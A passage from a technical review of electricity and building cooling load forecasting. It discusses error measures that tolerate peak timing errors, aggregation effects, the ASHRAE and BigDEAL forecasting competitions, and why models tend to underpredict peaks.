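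More sophisticated models can also have low errors without reproducing the shape of household load. Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting*, trained nine neural networks to minimize squared error on data from 560 London homes. For forecasts one day ahead from one day of past load, the networks had average squared errors of 0.165 to 0.177, compared with 0.240 for copying the previous day. But copying did better on the Fréchet distance, which compares the shapes of two curves while allowing some difference in timing. Lower is better on this measure, and copying scored 0.712, while the networks scored 0.953 to 0.991. Copying keeps spikes at full size, which may explain part of its advantage. It can't explain all of it, because a classical statistical model with smoother forecasts scored 0.631.

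### Letting forecast values move

Haben and colleagues proposed an error measure that forgives small mistakes in timing. For a day of 48 half-hours, it works as follows:

1. Choose a displacement limit, w, the number of half-hours by which a forecast value may move in either direction.
2. Calculate the cost of pairing each forecast value f_i with each actual value x_j, which is |f_i − x_j|^p. Haben and colleagues used p = 4.
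3. Give any pair more than w half-hours apart a cost so high that the best matching will never include it.
4. Find the matching with the lowest total cost, using each forecast value and each actual value exactly once.

The last step is known as the assignment problem, and it also arises when a manager has to give each worker one job at the lowest total cost. An algorithm called the Hungarian method solves it without trying every combination. The adjusted error is

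E_w = min over P of ‖Pf − x‖_p

where P is any reordering of the forecast that respects the limit, and ‖·‖_p means adding up the p-th powers of the errors and taking the p-th root. With w = 0, no value can move and the result is the ordinary error.

The error measure proposed by Haben and colleagues uses each forecast value only once, so a forecast with one spike cannot match two actual spikes. Dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, aligns two series by repeating points, so one forecast spike could match both. Haben and colleagues rejected it partly because it would penalize forecasts too little for predicting the wrong number of peaks.

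In the four-half-hour example, a limit of w = 1 lets the forecast spike move from the second half-hour to the first or third. The spike forecast is then wrong only when the actual spike comes in the fourth, so its expected squared error falls from 13.5 to 4.5. The plateau forecast's error stays at 6.75, because swapping equal values changes nothing. The spike forecast also has a lower absolute error than the zero forecast, 1.5 compared with 3.

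For the 600 homes, Haben and colleagues set w = 3, which allows shifts of up to an hour and a half. The table shows how many homes fell into each group.

| Forecast | Beat the flat forecast on ordinary error | Beat it only on adjusted error | Did not beat it on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged adjustment | 360 | 208 | 32 |
| Last week | 105 | 270 | 225 |

Haben writes in a later article that a flat forecast beat a more realistic one in 35% of homes. That figure matches the 208 homes where the adjustment reversed the result. Adding the 32 homes where the flat forecast did better with or without the adjustment raises the share to 40%.

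### How far is too far?

The main objection to this measure is that the result depends on w. Raising w can lower a forecast's error but never increase it, and it leaves a flat forecast's error unchanged. With w = 3 in the four-half-hour example, a spike placed in any half-hour can be moved to any other, so a random guess gets a perfect score. Some of the 208 reversals may therefore reflect lucky matches. The averaged-adjustment forecast has a further advantage because it is built and scored with the same kind of matching.

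Haben and colleagues checked for chance matches in their three homes by measuring how far the forecast values moved, giving more weight to the peaks. In the home with regular peaks, the values moved only a little, even when the limit on movement was high. In the other two, with limits below ten half-hours, the values moved about as far as they would have if assigned at random. For those two homes, a lower adjusted error is weak evidence that the forecast predicted the real peaks.

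The best limit also depends on how people will use the forecast. A battery can still reduce a peak that comes half an hour from the predicted time, but a forecast that is off by five hours is little help. Haben and colleagues suggest that predicting a peak too late should be penalized more than predicting it too early, since the battery has to be charged in time, but their measure penalizes both equally.

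*Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting* (2020) chose the limit to suit the aims of a home energy management system. It used a nearest-neighbor model, which forecasts from similar past cases, and tried different limits when judging similarity. In simulations of 100 homes, the best settings cut peak load by over 22.5% on average compared with ordinary Euclidean distance, which allows no movement, but did not significantly improve cost or self-sufficiency. A limit that helps reduce peaks may therefore do little for other aims. The peak reduction might also be smaller if the operator had to choose the limit in advance.

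Another approach is to judge forecasts directly by their results. *An Economic Evaluation of Supervised Learning* (Houben, 2025) compares forecasting methods using an economic measure for peak load management alongside the usual statistical ones. Haben also suggests giving the battery controller several possible days instead of one forecast. For the home in the example, these could be four equally likely evenings, each with a 3 kW spike at a different time. The controller could then prepare for the full peak without anyone choosing a displacement limit.

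### Why adding homes together helps

If N homes like the one in the example each have a 3 kW spike that falls independently in one of the four half-hours, their mean combined load in each half-hour is 0.75N kW. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of N, because homes with a spike in a given half-hour partly offset those without one. It is √(3/N) times the mean.

| Homes | Mean load in each half-hour | Standard deviation as share of mean | Expected peak | Plateau's shortfall at the peak |
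|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 kW | 173% | 3 kW | 75% |
| 100 | 75 kW | 17% | about 90 kW | 17% |
| 10,000 | 7,500 kW | 1.7% | about 7,650 kW | 2% |

The plateau that was useless for one home is a good forecast for 10,000 homes together. The timing of each home's spike is still just as hard to predict, but it hardly affects the total.

Real homes are not independent, since many people cook at the same time and a cold evening affects everyone. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, used a year of data from more than 180,000 customers in California to measure how much aggregation helps. They fitted the curve

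relative error = √(α₀/W^p + α₁)

where W is the group's average hourly consumption. The exponent p here controls how quickly the error falls as the group grows. The α₀ term represents errors that cancel as the group grows, and α₁ represents errors that remain. For their simplest model, forecasting one hour ahead, the curve gives an error of about 54% of average load at 1 kWh an hour and 7% at 100 kWh. Adding customers stopped helping much beyond about 2,200 kWh an hour, or roughly 2,000 homes, and the error leveled off at 2.1%. Models that used more past hours reduced this floor to about 1.2%.

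Day-ahead forecasts for London homes show the same slowdown in much smaller groups. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neural network's average absolute error was 48.6% of mean load for single homes, 21.2% for groups of 10 and 8.4% for groups of 100. If the errors had been independent, the error for 100 homes would have been about 4.9%, a tenth of the error for one.

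*Forecasting Residential Heating and Electricity Demand with Scalable, High-Resolution, Open-Source Models* (2025) tested the effect of shared errors more directly. The percentage error of the combined estimate fell quickly as more buildings were added if they were sampled at different times, but when they all came from the same hour, the error for electricity was still 28.8% with 2,500 buildings. Inaccurate weather data can push every estimate for the same hour in the same direction, and adding more buildings does not cancel that error.

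Aggregation also doesn't help if the forecasts for individual homes are mostly too low. The zero forecast had the lowest absolute error for one home, but adding up 100 zero forecasts gives zero for a group that uses 75 kW on average. Nguyen, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks in short-term load forecasting*, found a milder version of this in 228 London homes, using models trained on absolute error. In the last of three test periods, one standard neural network had an average error of 153 watt-hours per home per half-hour, compared with 186 for copying the previous day. When they added up the forecasts for all the homes, the network's error was 18.2%, compared with 7.6% for copying the previous day.

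The RMSE of the total was 18.8 kWh per half-hour, but it would have been about 4.6 kWh if the network's errors had been independent and averaged zero. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models learn regular patterns well but underestimate spikes. Training on absolute error probably contributes, because it pushes forecasts toward the median, which is usually below the mean for a spiky load. Training the same models on squared error would help show how much.

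### Peak error from postal areas to feeders

*Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) measured errors at high demand for 115 Swiss postal areas, 387 British substations and 485 British feeders, the local lines that connect homes to a substation. A half-hour counted as high demand if load per meter was at least 80% of a reference level, the 99th percentile of the previous 14 days. The foundation model Chronos-2 had the lowest errors at high demand at all three levels. The table gives its percentage error and its absolute error as a share of the reference level.

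| Level | Percentage error at high demand | Absolute error at high demand | Absolute error at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal areas | 4.53% | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| Substations | 9.45% | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| Feeders | 16.14% | 0.138 | 0.091 |

The absolute error was slightly smaller at high demand than at other times for postal areas, but about 50% larger for feeders. Some of the difference between these levels may come from comparing two countries. The study did not include single homes.

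On the feeders, averaging load at the same time of day over the previous seven days gave the lowest overall absolute error, 0.091 compared with 0.094 for Chronos-2. At high demand, the average's error was 0.199, compared with 0.138 for Chronos-2. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had also chosen forecasts above Chronos-2's median, with an estimated 65 to 70% chance that load would stay below them. Higher forecasts do better on half-hours selected for high load, for the reasons behind the forecaster's dilemma, but here they reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

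These errors do not show whether the forecasts were too low or put the peaks at the wrong time. In their earlier *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting*, Haben, Arora and colleagues (2021) thought the double penalty probably also affects small feeders but found no study that had tested this. One way to test it would be to score the feeder forecasts with and without a small displacement limit, provided the test also included spikes placed at random.

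## Cooling load in buildings: the ASHRAE prediction competition

Cooling load is the heat that a building's cooling system has to remove. On a hot afternoon, it depends on the weather of the past few days, the moisture in the air and the number of people inside. If the cooling system is too small to meet the full load, the meter records less cooling than the building needs.

Many university campuses chill water at a central plant and pipe it to their buildings, where meters measure the heat that the water carries away. In late 2019, ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, held a machine-learning competition called the Great Energy Predictor III, which included readings from chilled-water meters.

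### One year of readings to predict the next two

The contestants received hourly readings for 2016 and had to predict every hour of 2017 and 2018. The data came from 2,380 meters in 1,448 buildings at 16 sites (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020, *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition*). About 73% of the buildings were on university campuses. Chilled water was measured by 498 of the meters (Fu and Miller, 2021, *Using Google Trends as a proxy for occupant behavior*), and the others measured electricity, steam or hot water.

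The organizers wanted models that could estimate how much energy a building would have used without an energy-saving renovation. They therefore gave contestants the actual weather for all three years, so the results include no errors from weather forecasts. But contestants had no recent readings for most meters, whereas a day-ahead forecaster would know the previous day's load. For both reasons, the competition's errors are a poor guide to those of a day-ahead cooling forecast.

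The competition drew 4,370 participants. All five winning entries averaged the predictions of several models and relied heavily on boosted trees. The first-place team, Matthew Motoki and Isamu Yamashita, removed anomalous readings, built 28 inputs from the weather, calendar and building data, and trained separate models for different meter types, building uses and sites. They combined two kinds of boosted trees with a neural network.

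The extra complexity added little accuracy. The first-place entry scored 1.231 and the fifth-place entry 1.237, where lower is better. According to the organizers' *ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor 3 solution analysis* (2020), the first-place entry took 8,320 minutes to run, or almost six days, and the fifth-place entry took 61 minutes on the same type of computer.

Cleaning the data seems to have mattered more. *Gradient boosting machines and careful pre-processing work best* (Miller, Hao and Fu, 2022) surveyed leading contestants, and over 70% of respondents rated data cleaning very or extremely important. The second-place team inspected every building's readings by eye.

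Data cleaning can also remove genuine readings. On 12 US buildings, the automatic checks in *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* (2026) set aside 4.2% of the training readings in one run and 7.0% in another. The researchers had not altered many of the readings that were flagged. If a rule for removing outliers also discards genuine readings from the hottest afternoons, the model has even fewer peaks to learn from.

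### A score based on ratios

The competition used the root mean squared logarithmic error, or RMSLE:

RMSLE = √[ (1/n) Σ (ln(pᵢ + 1) − ln(aᵢ + 1))² ]

Here pᵢ is the prediction, aᵢ is the actual reading and n is the number of readings. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined when a meter reads zero. The difference between two logarithms depends on the ratio of the two loads, so a prediction 20% too low adds about the same error for a small building as for a large one. Miller and colleagues chose this score so that the largest consumers would not dominate it.

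The winning score of 1.231 is equivalent to every prediction being about 3.4 times too high or too low. Typical errors were probably much smaller, because the score penalizes false zeros heavily. If a model predicts 1,000 kW and a broken meter reads zero, the squared logarithmic error is 47.7, compared with 0.05 for predicting 800 kW when the load is 1,000 kW. One hour of a broken meter adds as much to the total error as about 960 hours of peaks forecast 20% too low, so a team that wanted to win had good reason to look for faulty readings first.

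For a given actual load, the score penalizes low predictions more than high ones. When the load is 1,000 kW, the penalty is 0.48 for predicting 500 kW and 0.16 for predicting 1,500 kW. But logarithms also shrink the differences between high loads, so the best prediction can still be below the mean load. For the small building whose load was equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9 kW, the best prediction is 4.3 kW, below the mean of 5 kW.

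### Where the errors were large

In *Limitations of machine learning for building energy prediction*, Miller, Picchetti and colleagues (2021) combined the competition's 50 best entries and examined the remaining errors. Errors were acceptable on 79.1% of the test data. On another 16.1% they were larger, but better data or methods could probably reduce them. The remaining 4.8% had the largest errors, which the researchers considered unlikely to be predictable with any method.

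The share of test data with unacceptable errors was under 10% for electricity and over 60% for hot water. It was just over 46% in technology and science buildings and less than 14% in public service buildings. Laboratories often run equipment on schedules that can't be inferred from weather and calendar data, which may explain some of the difference between building types.

Fu and Miller report chilled-water results for a simpler boosted-tree model that a contestant had shared. They trained it on data from 2016, tested it on data from 2017, and grouped the meters by how closely their readings followed internet search trends. The RMSLE was 0.95 and 1.23 in the two chilled-water groups, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 in the three electricity groups. Some of this gap may come from cool weather, when chilled-water use can fall to almost nothing. Under RMSLE, predicting 10 kW when the meter reads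 zero is as large an error as predicting 90 kW when it reads 1,000 kW.

Many of the moderate errors affected several buildings at a site at once, mostly during holidays and campus breaks. Buildings usually use less energy then, so a model that didn't account for a break would tend to predict too much. These errors are probably weak evidence of how models perform on the hottest working days.

The competition results do not show whether the models underestimated peak cooling. RMSLE does not show whether a prediction was too high or too low, and the overview by Miller and colleagues does not report errors by load level. The later error analysis sorted errors by duration, abruptness, size and number of buildings affected, but not by direction. Miller and colleagues suggest peak load as a possible target for a future competition.

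### Why a model of log load predicts too little

The winning models' training still gives a reason to expect low predictions. The top four teams trained their models on the logarithm of the meter reading, because minimizing the squared error of the logarithm also minimizes the competition's score. A model trained this way learns to predict the average of log load. If log load is symmetric around its average, converting that average back to kilowatts gives the median load, which is below the mean when load is skewed toward high values.

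Suppose that, for a given set of inputs, log load follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ = 0.3, and the median load is 1,000 kW. Load can then be written as 1,000 × e^(σZ), where Z has a standard normal distribution. The average of e^(σZ) is e^(σ²/2), so

mean load = 1,000 × e^(0.3²/2) = 1,000 × e^0.045 ≈ 1,046 kW

The model predicts 1,000 kW, 4.4% below the mean. This shortfall, called retransformation bias, affects every forecast, not only those for days selected for high load, so it adds to the underestimate from regression to the mean.

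The standard correction is to multiply each prediction by e^(s²/2), where s² is the variance of the model's errors in log load, preferably measured on data outside the training set. This makes the forecast an unbiased estimate of load in kilowatts, but contestants had no reason to do it because it would raise the RMSLE slightly, from 0.300 to 0.303 in this example.

The correction assumes that errors in log load are normally distributed with the same spread on all days. Suppose instead that their standard deviation is 0.2 on half the days and 0.4 on the other half. A correction based on the pooled variance then makes forecasts 3% too high on the more predictable days and 3% too low on the others. If the hottest days are harder to predict, forecasts will still be too low when cooling load is highest.

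False zeros cause a larger problem. If the meter in the example reads zero in 2% of hours at random, the average of log load falls enough that the model predicts only 871 kW. The zeros also inflate the variance of the errors, so the standard correction raises the prediction to about 1,450 kW. A model trained on ordinary squared error would predict the average reading, 1,025 kW. Cleaning the data therefore matters much more when the target is a logarithm.

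Another correction, called smearing, multiplies the prediction by the average of e^(error) over past errors in log load. It does not require the errors to be normally distributed, and it would recover the average reading of 1,025 kW here. However, that average still includes the false zeros, and smearing assumes that errors are equally spread on hot and mild days. If there are enough hot days, the forecaster can relax this assumption by calculating a separate factor for them.

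### Stored heat, humidity and people

Walls, floors and furniture absorb heat during hot weather and release it slowly. The third day of a heat wave can therefore need more cooling than the first, even at the same outdoor temperature. Suppose that stored heat will eventually add 200 kW to a building's cooling load, and that the extra load after t days of heat is

200 × (1 − e^(−t/2)) kW

The cooling load is 79 kW after one hot day, 126 kW after two, 155 kW after three and 173 kW after four. A model whose only weather input is the current temperature can't distinguish these days. If it learns their average, 133 kW, its forecast will be about 55 kW too high after the first day and 40 kW too low after the fourth. Short hot spells are more common than long ones in most records, which would lower the learned average and increase the shortfall late in a long heat wave.

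Temperatures from earlier hours and days can help, and the third- and fourth-place entries included lagged weather. But in *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data*, adding lagged weather and more calendar information to a boosted-tree model raised its error by 4%. The researchers did not retune the model for the added inputs, and the 4% is an average over all hours, so lagged weather might still have helped during heat waves.

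Humidity adds to the cooling load because a cooling system also has to condense water out of the air. In a building that draws in 12 kilograms of outdoor air a second, cooling that air from 32 to 24 °C takes about 97 kW. Reducing its moisture from 18 to 10 grams of water per kilogram of air takes another 235 kW. Two afternoons with the same temperature can therefore have very different cooling loads. The competition's weather data included the dew point, a measure of moisture, so its models could learn this effect.

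The contestants had no direct information on how many people were in each building. People give off heat and moisture, and they add more by opening doors and running equipment. In a large hotel in northern China, including changes in occupancy as an input to a neural network cut its average absolute error by 20.56 kW, according to *A hybrid prediction model for hotel cooling load*.

Indirect measures of occupancy may not work as well. Fu and Miller used the national volume of internet searches for topics such as "Microsoft Excel" to estimate when people were at work or on campus. This cut errors on public holidays by 24% for the electricity meters that matched the searches best, but slightly raised overall errors for chilled water, which they attribute to the stronger effect of weather on cooling. National search data also can't show how full a particular building is.

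### When the chillers reach their limit

A chiller, the machine that cools the water, can remove only so much heat. Once it reaches full capacity, the rooms get warmer and the meter stops rising. If D is the cooling needed to hold the rooms at their set temperature and C is the capacity, the meter records the smaller of the two:

Y = min(D, C)

The table shows the effect for a plant with a capacity of 1,000 kW when the cooling needed on a given type of day is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 kW.

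| Average cooling needed | Average on the meter | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 800 kW | 799 kW | 1 kW |
| 950 kW | 930 kW | 20 kW |
| 1,100 kW | 992 kW | 108 kW |

A model that learns the meter readings perfectly will predict 992 kW on the hottest days. It will pass every test that compares forecasts with readings, because the missing 108 kW is not in the data. That forecast suits someone buying electricity for the existing chillers, but an engineer who used it to size a new plant would underestimate how much cooling the building requires.

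To estimate the cooling needed, the modeler can treat readings at full capacity as lower limits. Training then maximizes

Σ ln f(yᵢ) + Σ ln P(D ≥ C)

where the first sum covers hours below capacity and the second covers hours at capacity. Here f is the probability density that the model gives to the reading, and P(D ≥ C) is the probability it gives to a need at or above capacity. Statisticians call this censored regression. It requires a record of when the plant was at its limit, which is harder to identify because many chillers lose capacity in hot weather. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution above the limit, where there are no readings to check it.

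The limit affects later hours too. If the plant cannot meet the afternoon cooling demand, the rooms and walls are warmer than usual in the evening, and the chillers may run at full capacity after the outdoor temperature has dropped. A model without indoor temperatures or recent load could underestimate the evening load as well.

### Neural networks on high-load days

Direct measurements of neural-network error at peak cooling load seem to be rare, and the evidence from related studies is mixed. *A Comparative Study of Multi-Scale Hybrid Deep Learning Frameworks* (2026) tested several networks on daily electricity demand in central Pakistan, where demand is higher in summer than in winter. The researchers divided the test days into thirds by actual load. Their own model had an average absolute error of 96 kW on the high-load days and 209 kW on the low-load days. The other networks were also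 more accurate on high-load days, in both kilowatts and percentages.

High load is therefore not always harder to predict. However, the top third of days includes many ordinary summer days, and daily totals hide the afternoon peak. An average absolute error also does not show whether the remaining errors were underestimates. The data cover all uses of electricity, so they show the effect of air conditioning only indirectly.

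The clearest recent evidence of underprediction comes from heating. Efkarpidis, Kothona and Christoforidis (2026), in *Comparative review of hybrid forecasting models for short-term prediction*, compared 13 methods on heating and hot-water demand in Scottish homes. The most accurate split past demand into faster and slower fluctuations before passing it to a neural network. It predicted local peaks well but underestimated the highest spikes. Two other methods, including a neural-network method designed for cooling load, produced smooth curves that missed most peaks.

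Some of these misses may come from unpredictable timing, as with household electricity. The smooth curves are a reason to check cooling models for the same problem, but the size of the error could be quite different because cooling in a large building changes more gradually.

### Combining a physical model with a learned one

A physical model can supply knowledge about heat that a short record of hot days does not contain. The simplest kind treats a building like an electrical circuit. Its walls resist the flow of heat and its mass stores heat:

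C_b × dT/dt = (T_out − T) / R + Q − L

T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, R the resistance of the walls and C_b the heat needed to warm the building by one degree. Q is the heat from sunlight, people and equipment, and L is the heat that the cooling system removes. The left side is the rate at which the building stores heat. More detailed versions include a separate temperature for the walls, which lets the model reproduce the slow build-up of heat over several days.

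Fasiello describes a hybrid of this type for a pilot building in the ENTRANCE project. The physical model makes a first estimate, and a neural network learns to predict its error. Forecasters can use the same approach for cooling load, which could reduce underestimation at the peaks.

Suppose average load is 700 kW and the expected load on a very hot day is 1,260 kW. A purely learned model trained on too few hot days might predict only 90% of the rise above average, giving a forecast of 1,204 kW. If a physical model predicts 1,200 kW, a network that learns 90% of the remaining 60 kW brings the forecast to 1,254 kW. The second forecast is closer because the network's 10% shortfall applies to the 60 kW gap from the physical estimate instead of the 560 kW gap from average load. The advantage shrinks or disappears if the physical model is badly wrong.

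Measured gains from hybrid models can be large when data are scarce. For one industrial park with a small sample of summer data, using machine learning to infer the missing heat from people and equipment cut the overall error of a physical cooling model by about 34.5%. Because this figure compares the hybrid only with the physical model and is not specific to peaks, it does not show how much the hybrid would improve on a purely learned model at the peaks.

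Another option is to train a neural network with physical rules, as *Physics informed long short term memory networks* does for air-conditioning load that responds to electricity prices. It adds terms to the loss function that push the network to respond to its inputs in the physically correct direction and to keep load within set limits. The rule on direction could stop a network from predicting less cooling as the weather gets hotter. The limits suit a forecast of the power the equipment will draw, but a limit set at the chillers' capacity would also prevent the network from predicting cooling demand above that capacity.

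## The BigDEAL Challenge 2022: forecasting the daily maximum directly

A forecaster who needs only the day's highest load can train a model on daily peaks and ignore the other hours. This avoids the shortfall that comes from taking the highest of 24 hourly averages, but it leaves only one observation a day to learn from. Contestants in the BigDEAL Challenge 2022, a competition in forecasting daily peaks, had to choose between this approach and taking the maximum of an hourly forecast. Hong (2022), who directs the Big Data Energy Analytics Laboratory (BigDEAL) at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, invited every finalist to submit a paper on its method.

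### The competition

The challenge attracted 121 contestants from 27 countries, who formed 78 teams. In the qualifying match, they received a US utility's hourly load for 2002 to 2006 and hourly temperatures for 2002 to 2007. Their three tasks were to predict the load in every hour of 2007, the size of each daily peak and the hour of each daily peak. Hong and Shukla (2022) report in *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Qualifying Match Results* that between 40 and 43 teams completed each task. Fourteen teams reached the final by beating a benchmark on at least one task. The benchmark was a linear regression on calendar variables, current and past temperatures, and moving averages of temperature.

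The finalists forecast daily peaks in 2018 for three local distribution companies in the United States, using hourly data from 2015 to 2017. Each of the six rounds covered one to three months. The organizers supplied day-ahead temperature forecasts but released the actual loads only after each round. Unlike an operator, contestants therefore did not know the previous day's load, so their errors are probably larger than those of an ordinary day-ahead forecast.

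The final had three scores:

- Magnitude was the MAPE of the daily peaks.
- Timing gave one penalty point for a peak forecast one hour early or late, two points per hour for errors of two to four hours, and 10 points for anything larger.
- Shape compared the five hours around the actual peak, after dividing the actual and forecast loads by their own daily peaks.

None of these scores shows whether the forecasts were too low. A forecast that is 20% too low in every hour gets a perfect shape score, because the division cancels the error. MAPE slightly favors low forecasts, but with errors of about 5%, the forecast that minimizes it is only about 0.4% below the median.

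Rubattu, Maroni and Corani (2023), in *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting*, give the final rankings, some of which appear below.

| Team | Overall | Magnitude | Timing | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amperon | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| KIT-IAI | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Overfitters | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| peaky-finders | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| swissknife | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Regression benchmark | 10 | 7 | 14 | 8 |

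*BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Final Leaderboard* (Hong and Shukla, 2022) shows that only four teams beat the benchmark on all three scores. A linear regression with a good set of temperature inputs outscored more than half of the finalists on magnitude.

The training data for the first round contained 26,304 hourly loads for each company but only 1,096 daily peaks. The hourly data hold less than 24 times as much information because neighboring hours are similar, but they still give a flexible model much more to learn from. An hourly forecast also provides the timing and shape that the contest required. The swissknife, KIT-IAI and peaky-finders teams, described below, all modeled hourly load.

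### Boosted trees at several time scales

Rubattu and colleagues entered as team swissknife and used boosted trees. In the qualifying match, most of their accuracy came from past temperatures. Adding temperatures from the previous 48 hours cut the error on daily peaks from 4.48% to 3.29% in years they had held out for testing. Load was also growing over time, and trees cannot continue a trend beyond their training data. Removing the trend before training and adding it back afterwards cut the error on hourly load from 6.18% to 4.81%.

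They then created hundreds more inputs, grouped those that were closely correlated, and shuffled the values in one group at a time to measure how much the error rose. If it rose little, they dropped the group. This lowered the peak error only from 3.21% to 3.08%.

For the final, the trees predicted a mean and a variance for each hour, which together define a normal distribution. Rubattu and colleagues also trained models to predict total load over 2, 4, 6 and 12 hours, an approach called a temporal hierarchy. The forecasts for shorter periods usually don't sum to those for longer ones, so a step called reconciliation adjusts them all until they do. Suppose the hourly model forecasts 50 and 52 megawatt-hours (MWh) for two consecutive hours, but the two-hour model forecasts 106 MWh. If the two estimates of the total are independent and equally reliable, reconciliation gives a total of 104 MWh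 and raises each hourly forecast by 1 MWh.

The hierarchy barely improved the peak forecasts. Over the first five rounds, the errors for the three companies fell from 4.97% to 4.90%, from 5.51% to 5.48% and from 4.83% to 4.79%. This is unsurprising, because reconciliation corrects the level of several hours together and doesn't account for the chance that one of them will turn out well above its mean.

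The predicted distributions improved more, although they remained too wide. Intervals meant to contain 90% of hourly loads contained more than 98%, even after reconciliation. An operator who used them to set reserves would hold more than necessary.

### Simulating whole days with a neural network

KIT-IAI, the team from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used a conditional invertible neural network. Heidrich, Hertel and colleagues explain in *Using conditional Invertible Neural Networks to perform mid-term peak load forecasting* that the network learns a reversible transformation between a day's 24 loads and 24 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The transformation depends on the calendar, the temperature and a forecast of the slowly changing average load.

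Write x for the day's loads, c for these conditions and f for the transformation. The probability density of the loads is then

p(x | c) = φ(f(x; c)) × |det J|

where φ is the density of 24 independent standard normal numbers. J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space of possible days. Training adjusts the network to make the observed days as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

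½‖f(x; c)‖² − log |det J|

plus a penalty on large parameters. To forecast, the program draws 24 random numbers and runs the transformation backward, which produces a plausible day of load.

KIT-IAI simulated a 24-hour period starting at every hour, so each hour appeared in 24 simulations. The team took the median of the 24 values for each hour and used the day's highest median as its peak forecast. This loses much of the benefit of simulating whole days, because the medians flatten the simulated peaks if they fall in different hours. Averaging the simulated peaks instead would avoid this.

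The results show signs of this flattening. Heidrich and colleagues report signed average percentage errors for four versions of the network. The peak forecasts were 1.7 to 3.0% too low for the second company, 1.0 to 1.6% too low for the third, and 0.4 to 1.3% too high for the first. In all 12 combinations of version and company, the error at the peak was 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points further toward underestimation than the error for the full hourly forecast. Regression to the mean on high-load days doesn't explain this, because the comparison includes the peak of every day.

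The paper's formula makes a positive error an overestimate, but its discussion of the results treats a positive error as an underestimate. The September–October round supports the second reading. Hurricane Florence caused power cuts that month, so forecasts should have been too high, and the errors for the first and third companies are negative. Those overestimates also make the usual underestimation look smaller. For the third company, 19 of the 20 errors from the other five rounds are underestimates.

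One version of the network had average peak errors of 3.5%, 3.9% and 4.1% for the three companies, compared with 4.0%, 4.4% and 4.6% for an ordinary neural network with the same inputs. The peaky-finders report errors of about 5%, yet they finished above KIT-IAI on magnitude. The two papers probably tested their models under different conditions, so their errors can't be compared fairly.

### The peaky-finders

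*Predicting the magnitude and timing of peak electricity demand* (Donaldson, Browell and Gilbert) describes the simplest of the three entries. The peaky-finders forecast hourly load with a linear regression and with boosted trees, averaged the two forecasts, and took the highest hour of each day. Over the six rounds, the error in the peak was 5.31% for the regression, 5.26% for the trees and 5.05% for their average.

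Both models predicted the logarithm of load, and the trees minimized absolute error. These choices tend to make peak forecasts too low, as does using the highest hourly forecast as the daily peak.

To allow for errors in the temperature forecast, the team also ran each model with temperatures shifted one hour earlier and one hour later, and averaged the three results. This tripled the computing time and cut the error by only 0.01 percentage points. Giving more weight in training to hours near the daily peak reduced the error slightly more, from 5.05% to 4.96%.

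The team had trouble using such small gains during the contest because a single round is too short to choose between models with such similar errors. The team first used the extra weight in the fifth round, the only round in which the weight made the peak forecasts worse. It then dropped the weighting for the sixth round, where keeping it would have cut the error from 4.19% to 4.00%.

The hurricane occurred during the fifth round, and the error for the average of the two models rose to 7.65%. Donaldson and colleagues doubt that contests should include such events without information about outages. Operators would have known about the storm and could have lowered their forecasts.

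The standard deviation of the peak hour was about one hour in summer but about six in winter, when the peak could come in the morning or the evening. On one day, load at the evening peak was almost the same as it had been eight hours earlier. A forecast that placed the peak at the wrong one of these two times would get the maximum timing penalty, although the error would hardly matter to an operator preparing for the highest load.

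### Combining hourly and daily information

*Daily peak electrical load forecasting with a multi-resolution approach* (Amara-Ouali, Fasiolo and colleagues, 2021) compared hourly and daily methods more directly, using national demand in Britain from July 2011 to June 2016. The high-resolution models forecast demand for each of the day's 48 half-hours and took the maximum. The low-resolution models predicted the daily peak from daily inputs, such as the highest and lowest temperature and the previous day's peak. The multi-resolution models also predicted the daily peak, but from the full half-hourly record of temperature and the previous day's load.

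One group of models was additive, meaning that the forecast is a sum of smooth curves, one for each input or combination of inputs. In the multi-resolution version, temperature contributes

Σ φ(T_t, t), summed over the 48 half-hours

where T_t is the temperature in half-hour t, and the model learns the function φ from past days. A cold spell at 6 p.m. can therefore raise the peak forecast more than an equally cold spell at 3 a.m. The model has only one target per day, but it doesn't have to reduce the day's weather to a few summary values.

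The table gives the MAPE of the daily peak in the last year of data.

| Model | Half-hourly forecast, then maximum | Daily inputs | Multi-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with normal errors | 2.43% | 2.26% | 1.42% |
| Neural network | 1.47% | 2.11% | 1.56% |

Predicting the daily peak directly improved the additive model a little, and adding half-hourly inputs improved it much more. The neural network was most accurate when trained on every half-hour and less accurate with fewer targets. The multi-resolution network made very large errors in its first months, when it had little data. The most accurate model was a multi-resolution additive model with a heavier-tailed error distribution. Its error was 1.41%, which was not significantly different from that of the half-hourly network.

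Direct training is therefore not always more accurate. These tests used recorded temperatures, so the errors would be larger with weather forecasts. The results also do not show how much of the improvement came from reducing underestimates.

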